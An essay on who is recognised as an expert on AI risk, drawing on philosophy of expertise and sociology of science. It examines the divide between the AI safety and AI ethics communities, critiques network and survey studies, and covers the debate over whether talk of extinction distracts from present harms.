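# Epistemic authority in AI safety: who is recognised as qualified to define intelligence and risk

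## What epistemic authority is and who claims it over AI

A person or organisation has epistemic authority in a domain when others take their word as a reason to believe claims about it. A virologist, for example, has epistemic authority on viruses but not on unrelated subjects. The idea comes from philosophy and the sociology of science. It now matters in practice in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because governments, journalists and the public must act on claims about the technology that they cannot check. Some of these claims are about what the newest systems can do, and others are about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

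*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable AI models. They said the biggest companies were racing to build technology without understanding how to control it. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned as an engineer at Anthropic, thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and said extinction could follow. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified, and stressed the benefits of their systems and their attention to safety. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the four companies could not say how big the risk is. Four days before the hearing, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human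 extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported the opposite view from LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

A council member cannot verify Coxon's forecast or LeCun's dismissal of such forecasts, and both men have worked on AI at large companies. Journalists face the same difficulty when they choose whom to quote. A Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) includes a chapter titled "You're gonna have to trust somebody".

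### Being recognised and knowing

According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), a person is an authority for someone else in a particular domain, at a particular time, and with respect to a particular epistemic good, such as knowledge or understanding. If any of these changes, the person may no longer be an authority. For example, Coxon may be an authority for a council member on how Anthropic tests its models but not on how legislatures behave in a crisis. An engineer who leaves a lab also becomes less of an authority over time, because the lab keeps training models that the engineer never sees.

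Philosophers disagree about what makes one person, A, an epistemic authority for another, S. On a subjectivist account, S need only believe that A is in a substantially better position to know. On an objectivist account, A must actually be in that position, whatever S believes. Both accounts have odd consequences. The subjectivist account counts a charlatan as an authority for his followers, and allows two people to be authorities for each other on the same question. The objectivist account makes an obscure researcher an authority for people who have never heard of the researcher's work. Jäger favours a combination. In its fullest form, S must correctly believe that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's epistemic goals, and A's ability must come from being in a substantially advanced position. The requirement that A be prepared to help matters for AI because it excludes a lab scientist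 who knows the answer but has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Jäger calls this "recognized" authority, a term that requires the recognition to be correct. In everyday usage, people can be recognised as authorities without being authorities, and an older distinction is more useful for that sense. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes the objective expert, who holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain and has the skill to apply them to new questions, from the reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be one. A person can be either without being the other. The two are unusually hard to tell apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no known answers to check judgements against. An observer can document recognition by noting who testifies, whom newspapers quote and whom ministers appoint, but can only estimate actual expertise.

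Philosophers also disagree about how far to defer to an authority. Linda Zagzebski, whose view Jäger discusses, holds that an authority's belief should replace the listener's own reasons, because if the authority is right more often, mixing in one's own judgement lowers accuracy. Jäger objects that authorities are not omniscient, and that a layperson sometimes has a good reason that the authority never considered. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) treats AI systems themselves as authorities and argues that users should defer to a reliable system by default, except in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly missed. If the same conditions apply to human authorities, the disagreement between credentialed people alone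 is enough to rule out simple deference on AI risk.

### Goldman's five tests

Goldman asked how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over a rival while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in judging expertise, because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot judge. A council member, for example, cannot tell whether a given technique for reading a model's internal states works, but can watch how witnesses answer each other. If one witness offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence and the other never does, that is some sign of superior expertise, even to a listener who cannot assess the rebuttals. Goldman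 adds that quickness and polish are poor indicators, since coaching can produce both. Companies with communications departments are well placed to provide that coaching.

Credentials leave it to other experts to certify that a person has mastered the field, and in a young field that certification can be weak. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which surveys a panel over several rounds. People could qualify for the panel through two years of professional work on AI risk or three substantive academic works, and 228 of the 272 eligible experts had both. These rules are reasonable for a panel, but they measure engagement with the subject, and someone who meets both criteria can still be wrong about it.

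An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, almost everybody has an interest that could bias them. Lab staff draw salaries from the companies whose products they assess, LeCun has his own new AI company, and Coxon has become a prominent campaigner for regulation. The direction of the bias is not obvious either, since a lab can gain both by playing down the danger of its products and by playing up their power. Goldman worries more about biases that run through a whole research community, which may exaggerate its findings to win funds. That worry applies equally to safety researchers whose grants depend on funders' alarm and to machine-learning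 academics whose grants depend on funders' enthusiasm.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a statement that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can judge later. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right in this way must have some special way of knowing. A council member could likewise check old predictions about when a model would pass a particular test. Predictions of human extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, and each uneventful year counts only weakly against a forecast with no date. For the largest claims about AI, a listener therefore has to rely on the forecaster's record on smaller questions and hope that the skill carries over.

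### Agreement and independence

The remaining test, agreement among experts, misleads most easily, though it looks the simplest. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the experts reached their views independently. Suppose that an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement then doubles the odds of the claim, and ten independent endorsements multiply them by 1,024. A claim that began at odds of 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 per cent, ends at roughly 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. Now suppose that nine of the ten believe whatever the tenth believes. Their agreement was certain once the tenth had spoken, so it adds no evidence. The odds only double, to 2 to 100, a probability of about 2 per cent.

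Goldman derives the general result from Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim and let X and Y be two experts. The factor by which their joint endorsement multiplies the odds of H is

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H)

multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H).

The lower ratio measures everything that Y adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the ratio equals 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds whether the chance of Y following X is 80 per cent or 40 per cent, so Y need not be a slavish follower. The novice needs reason to think that Y might have caught an error that X missed, either through separate evidence or by scrutinising X's reasons.

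Followers who are partly independent add some support. If each of the nine followers were 1.2 times more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, the whole group would multiply the odds by about 10, raising the claim's probability from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. A small group can also outweigh a large one. Three independent dissenters who each halve the odds would together divide them by eight, which more than cancels the doubling from ten experts who all defer to one.

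AI safety is the research community centred on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography of this community by Ahmed and colleagues, who described close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. A hundred signatures from such a community may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. How many fewer depends on whether members test one another's arguments or just pass them on, which the signatures alone don't show. The same applies to sceptics of AI risk who share teachers or an employer.

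Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle of discounting non-independent opinions is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A blanket discount would be wrong, for instance, when a follower has chosen a leader with care, because the follower's agreement then gives some evidence that the leader is reliable, and Goldman's own ratio would exceed 1. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices' attempts to rate the reliability of conflicting experts will not dependably leave them with better-justified judgements, and that philosophers should give up the project. That does not help an official who still has to vote. Goldman claimed only a "decidedly mixed" result, and his tests are more useful for exposing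 bad reasons to trust someone, such as a long list of signatures, than for identifying which expert is right.

### Boundaries, kinds of expertise and trespassing

Goldman's novice starts with two people already put forward as experts. Sociologists of science have studied the earlier contest over who gets put forward. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term boundary work for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from other activities by publicly attributing selected characteristics to it. John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist and lecturer, presented science as empirical and useful when the rival was religion, and as abstract and pure when the rival was engineering. Science has all of these characteristics, so Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith; Tyndall chose which ones to present according to his audience and goal. Boundary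 work can expand a profession's authority into territory that others claim, shut out rivals by labelling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, and protect the profession's autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

LeCun's use of "deluded" is partly exclusionary, since he was questioning Amodei's fitness to judge as well as his judgement. The boundary of AI expertise has also moved within living memory. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes how specialists in neural networks, the technique behind today's leading models, once avoided the label "AI", while researchers in the rival symbolic tradition dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. The specialists returned to the label after neural networks succeeded. Galanos attributes much of this change to Geoffrey Hinton, who embraced the label again and became a media commentator on existential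 risk. A newer boundary separates AI safety from AI ethics, the community focused on fairness, accountability and the social harms of systems in use.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, wanted a theory of who ought to win such contests, not just a description of them, because politics moves faster than scientific consensus and officials must pick their experts before the dispute is settled. They sort expertise by what its holder can do. People with contributory expertise can advance the field itself, as engineers who design training methods do. People with interactional expertise, such as good specialist reporters or policy analysts, can hold an interesting conversation with practitioners and analyse their work but cannot do it themselves. Referred expertise belongs to managers who have done contributory work in a related science and so know what such work involves.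 Some lab executives fit this description better than either of the others. On this scheme, scientists have no special say outside their own specialism, and people with relevant experience but no certificates (others speak of "lay expertise") count as full experts.

Collins and Evans also warn that scientists one step removed from a dispute become certain sooner than the researchers at its centre, because they hear a second-hand summary while the researchers keep meeting counter-arguments. An official who takes advice on AI from a distinguished scientist in another field may therefore hear a more confident view than the specialists hold.

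Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, examines experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. The standard case is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it, and that many questions, which he calls hybridized questions, require the evidence or skills of more than one field. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hybridized question because it depends on how training shapes a model's behaviour, how well defenders can secure computer systems, and what firms and states do under competition. Hardly anyone is expert in all of these, so nearly everyone who answers confidently is trespassing in at least one field.

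Ballantyne concludes that people who realise they are trespassing should lower their confidence unless they have a good defence, such as showing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. He thinks such defences rarely succeed, but that people may still investigate questions beyond their competence. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk are likely cases of trespassing. According to Galanos, they popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming and influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018. But programming may not be the relevant skill. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This objection is especially strong for AI risk, where every discipline's authority is disputed and an accusation of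 trespass may itself be boundary work, so it is easier to defend lower confidence for everyone than a rule about who may speak.

### Who claims authority over AI

Several groups claim to know what machine intelligence is or how dangerous it may become, and each has a different kind of knowledge. Staff at the frontier labs know about unreleased models, failed experiments and internal safety practices, much of which outsiders cannot see. Academic machine-learning researchers understand the underlying methods and can publish criticism without having an employer's product to protect, but they often lack access to the largest systems. Safety researchers, some of whom work inside the labs, study how a capable system might deceive its overseers or escape their control, and some of their arguments concern systems that do not yet exist. Ethicists and social scientists study the effects of AI once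 institutions adopt it, including who is harmed by its errors, who can appeal, and how work changes.

Officials bring knowledge of law and administration, sometimes secret intelligence, and a duty to decide that the other groups do not share. Outside evaluators, who test a developer's model or review the developer's claims about it, offer results that the developer did not produce itself, within the limits of their access. People affected by AI systems, such as workers, patients and benefit claimants, know how a system behaves where it is used, including failures that its developers had no chance to see. An expert panel may not represent these groups in proportion to their relevant knowledge. Among the participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* who gave a type of organisation, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies.

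## How AI safety and AI ethics became separate expert communities

A field produces its own experts when it can recruit newcomers, judge and publish their work, pay them and recommend them to outsiders. In medicine, universities, journals and licensing boards do these jobs. The AI safety community built its own institutions for them over about twenty years, largely outside universities. AI ethics developed around academic conferences and older disciplines such as sociology and law. A minister looking for an expert on the dangers of AI may therefore get different names depending on which community they ask.

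### How AI safety trains and recognises its experts

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced its ideas to research on existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). They examined four settings in which the community shapes its members and develops its claims: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

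Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, debates the future of AI on forums and decides to make a career of reducing the risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers posted to the same forums. Someone who follows this path can join a technology company having taken their reading list, research questions and career plan from one community.

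Researchers also gain status through the forums. LessWrong, a discussion site for the "rationalist" movement, has become a meeting place for researchers in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, new members of LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators do not consider a professional job in alignment enough. Career advice affects whom newcomers look up to. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, complains that the advice organisation 80,000 Hours and similar outlets showcase researchers and academics more than founders.

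People without a relevant degree can build a reputation through forecasting, because anyone can publish a dated probability and wait for the outcome. The EA Forum has advertised several contests on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasts also change how the community works. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

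Safety researchers who write papers often need evidence about systems that do not exist yet. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, describes how they make the risk of rogue AI tangible through stress tests, small-scale replicas of a feared situation and "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can occur. Prize competitions reward particular kinds of work. SafeBench, a contest on the EA Forum, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. The people who set the question and appoint the judges help decide what counts as a good contribution, and the winners gain a credential.

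Much of the money for AI safety has come from a few donors. Ahmed and colleagues describe a surge in funding in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried supported the field through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt. The largest funder that Transformer discusses is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism also pays for much of the field's training. The best-known programme, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

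People then move between institutions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An official who consults a lab, a nonprofit evaluator and a government scientist may think of them as three independent sources, although they may have shared a training programme, a funder and a forum. Their agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among three people without such ties, by the reasoning on independence in the previous section.

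People built the AI safety community deliberately. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as work aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. People in other sciences do the same when they found a journal or a doctoral programme, though they usually have more funders and rivals.

### The route through deployed systems and academic conferences

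AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum when systems in use began to produce visible, documented harms. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both founded in 2018, became its main venues. They brought computer scientists together with social scientists, philosophers and lawyers, most of whom already had credentials from their own disciplines.

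The studies that established the reputation of AI ethics examined products. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on face-analysis software whose error rates differed by skin colour and sex, and work by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Such evidence gives experts credibility with officials because the harm has already happened and can be counted, and discrimination law already covers some of it. Lawyers in the field can then ask who is liable and how a person can appeal.

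To compare the evidence the two fields use, Silva had language models sort 69,290 papers by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Ten leading conferences had accepted the papers between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94 per cent relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a benchmark, and about 1 per cent used data from human participants. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 69 per cent used automated metrics and 10 per cent used participants' data. Ethics papers were also about six times as likely to study a deployed system and about twelve times as likely to include an audit. Since most ethics papers also rely on automated metrics, describing the two fields as engineers and sociologists exaggerates the difference. But a safety researcher can build a whole career without interviewing a user, and few people in AI safety could judge the work of an ethics researcher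 who specialises in interviews.

### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety) by dividing its safety matches by its total matches, and scored authors in the same way from their papers. After dropping everyone with only one paper, they drew a network linking people who had written together.

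They found that 83.1 per cent of the links stayed within one community. Among links that involved a safety author, 73.5 per cent led to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The three percentages can be checked against each other. Let *a* be the number of links between two safety authors, *b* the number between two ethics authors and *c* the number that cross. Then

a / (a + c) = 0.735 and b / (b + c) = 0.682, which give (a + b) / (a + b + c) = 0.831.

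If the same authors had formed links at random, about 51 per cent of links would have stayed within a community, far below the observed 83.1 per cent. The arithmetic works, however, only if every author is classed as either safety or ethics, and 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. The calculation seems either to leave out these authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, or to assign them to one field.

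The scoring also creates some of the separation. Co-authors each take part of their score from the paper they share, which makes them more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested significance by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the effect.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. This is their best-known finding, though the abstract describes it as 5 per cent of papers carrying more than 85 per cent of the bridges between the fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Almost all of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people write with a great many others, as in any such network, and very little of it comes from the divide. Removing the 200 best-connected authors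 cut the real figure to 50.8 per cent and the shuffled figure to 47.5 per cent, so the links between safety and ethics are no more fragile than links between random halves of the same network.

Another test measured the share of author pairs linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Such chains linked 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were randomised, which suggests a barrier. But they linked only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

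The keywords cause a different problem, because an author's choice of words can decide which community they are placed in. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "AI transparency" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "AI governance" are on the ethics list. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught 41 per cent of the papers that did not belong, and the ethics keywords caught 56 per cent. The language model filter removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keyword counts still determined the labels. When Silva re-sorted 4,317 of the same papers under a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems, 81 per cent of the ethics papers stayed in ethics, but only 27 per cent of the safety papers stayed in safety. Most of the other safety papers moved to general machine learning or to work on the reliability of ordinary models. The network's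 "safety community" therefore consists mostly of people who make machine learning more dependable, many of whom may have no particular view on extinction.

Leaving out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, has the opposite effect: it hides people who do belong. Roytburg and Miller reasonably excluded them because they are unreviewed, many reappear later as conference papers, and the search would have no natural limit. But much AI safety research appears mainly in preprints and on forums. Silva found just 28 conference papers on controlling untrustworthy models, scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals), tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Adding preprints could make the divide look wider, if staff at labs and nonprofits mostly write with each other, or narrower, if they write with academics outside the conference system. Roytburg and Miller's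 data can't show which. The safest reading is that researchers who study fairness and researchers who study robust or controllable models mostly publish within their own groups, and that nobody has yet measured how isolated the core of AI safety is.

### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. Their ethics collection consisted of all 1,770 papers in the AIES and FAccT proceedings. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from other sources, taking 383 from an earlier review and 1,397 from the websites of 35 labs and institutes and from individual researchers. They accepted preprints and excluded blog posts.

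Ethics papers qualified by where they appeared, and safety papers often by who wrote them. This fairly reflects how each field certifies its experts, but it affects the comparison because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection misses the more technical ethics papers published at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About two-thirds of the ethics papers Silva counted appeared at these conferences.

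One of the two authors then labelled every paper by hand with up to three kinds of risk. The fields shared seven concerns: models that nobody can interpret, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data, data that change after training, and malicious use. They often want different things from the same research. For example, ethics researchers want interpretability research to help people understand and challenge the automated decisions they receive, whereas safety researchers want it to help engineers see inside a model well enough to stop it from failing. Methods that involve the people affected were common in ethics and almost absent from safety. Safety researchers often monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but none of the ethics papers used this technique.

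The language of safety and ethics papers has grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may explain some of this trend by making all scientific prose more uniform.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers deal with the divide. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the disagreement and "focus on the technical work". Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing a conference or a standards committee while keeping to separate tracks. Critical bridging, which they recommend, means setting out the disagreements openly and working together on selected problems, for example by testing a model jointly. Their data show that the two sides have plenty to work on together, but not that bridging succeeds. The study also leaves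 out funding and ideology, which they concede may be the main causes of confrontation. They accept, too, that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would weaken regulation.

### A stated aim wider than the practice

The two fields' problems overlap heavily, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that nothing else justifies the boundary between them. They start from a definition that many safety researchers would accept, which they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, research on biased hiring software or breaches of privacy is AI safety. In practice, safety researchers often treat such work as marginal or as another field's subject. In philosophical terms, the Safety Conception is the field's manifest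 concept, the one its members take themselves to use, but not its operative concept, the one that governs how they apply the term.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two narrower concepts of AI safety in use. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They judge all three concepts by how well they explain what the field's central research has in common and whether using them helps to reduce harm.

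The Catastrophic Conception fails the first standard, they argue, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models and applies to harms of any size. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception fails because it leaves out some of the field's founding work, including philosophical arguments about why a capable agent might seek power.

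By the second standard, both narrow concepts automatically exclude useful projects and people. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments on a current model, and only the team that described its results as a step towards controlling future systems would count as doing AI safety. Researchers who describe their work this way are mostly those who already accept the catastrophic view. A government that invites "AI safety experts" to advise it will hear from them and not from the other team.

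To the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risks, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would still take priority, but only if work on them reduced harm the most. This is reasonable, but it assumes that funders and reviewers can compare measured and speculative harms on merit. If they tend to favour what they can measure, a separate field may be the only way to sustain work on speculative harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say they suspect that work on catastrophic risks would not reduce harm the most, but they don't argue for this.

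Silva's count supports their description of the practice. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Several papers found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are safety measures, worked badly for speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Silva's sorting rules produced part of the gap, because they assigned most research on social bias to ethics. To check the result without those rules, she examined the vocabulary of 254 papers on race and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

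Her figures fit the Catastrophic Conception less well. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Regardless of what safety researchers say about extinction, their field is narrow at these conferences mainly because they study models and seldom people.

The choice of definition has legal consequences. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety matter, with California's SB 1047, a bill which focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups to cooperate around without agreeing on what it means. This looseness makes it easier to pass a resolution, but it gives little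 guidance to an official who has to choose a safety adviser.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The communities quarrel most bitterly over which risks deserve attention. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics argue that speculation about extinction draws talent, money and political attention away from people AI already harms, and that this suits AI companies. Some on the safety side have been just as blunt in putting extinction first. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a television interview that once everybody is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

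Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge that such narratives distract in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

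The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. If the distraction argument applied here, these ratings should have fallen. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

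One result from the second experiment points the other way, as people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less. The difference was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and just missed significance after correction. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and a stray result of this size is unsurprising with so many tests.

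These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the critics are mainly worried about years of coverage and about funders, legislators and researchers, who have limited time and money. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. It is also unclear how much extinction captures the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on it have failed to produce sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

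Publication counts offer a rough test of whether safety has drawn researchers away from ethics. If it had, the share of papers on ethics should have fallen. Silva found that safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers between 2020 and 2025, while ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent and rose from 318 papers a year to 1,213. The ethics share did fall at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, to 4.2 per cent in 2025, and ethics might have grown faster without a rival. Overall, though, the new safety papers seem to have come mostly from elsewhere in a fast-growing field. The argument that safety displaces ethics is more plausible for company policy. Silva reports that most of the frameworks in which AI developers promise to act on dangerous capabilities contain no trigger for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. But nobody knows whether the companies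 would have included one without the talk of catastrophe.

### Insularity and neglect

The publication Transformer argues at length that a community that trains, funds, publishes and praises its own members may stop noticing its mistakes. Transformer belongs to the world it is criticising, since it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. It reports that language-processing researchers complain of newcomers from AI safety who ignore mainstream venues and "rediscover" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, "misguided", and has blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists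 who wanted to find language in chimpanzees read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers making this comparison want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

One defence of the safety community's development outside universities is that most academics avoided its subject when the community was forming. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says they regarded it as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". People who believed the problem was urgent could either wait for university departments to change their minds or build something outside them.

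Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in frontier AI research. Overworked reviewers in computer science have also used chatbots to review papers so often that ICML, a major conference, extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice. A detailed argument on LessWrong may well get a closer reading than a paper gets from an overworked reviewer.

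Forum readers choose what they read, and most of them share the author's assumptions. A hostile reviewer from another field is valuable because that reviewer does not share them. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in ordinary venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Only the last reason concerns urgency. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a remedy that would not require journals. Researchers would make their materials public and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders could challenge a claim without belonging to the network.

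The argument from neglect has also weakened. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and Silva counted 1,282 safety papers accepted at ten conferences in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. Hardly any of them dealt with scheming or dangerous capabilities, the subjects on which officials most often have to trust the community's claims.

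## What surveys of experts find, and how the choice of experts shapes the answer

An official who does not want to depend on a single community can ask what AI experts in general believe, and the quickest evidence is a signed statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Hinton and Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can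 be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Signatures are good evidence that some serious scientists worry about extinction, but they can't show how common the worry is, because nobody counts the people who declined to sign or never saw the text. Putting the same sentence to a defined group makes it possible to measure the share who agree, and that share depends on the group. In 2024 the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the 2023 sentence to 273 undergraduates, and about 40 per cent agreed. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares put it to people attending a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 whose answers they analysed, 93 per cent agreed before the talk.

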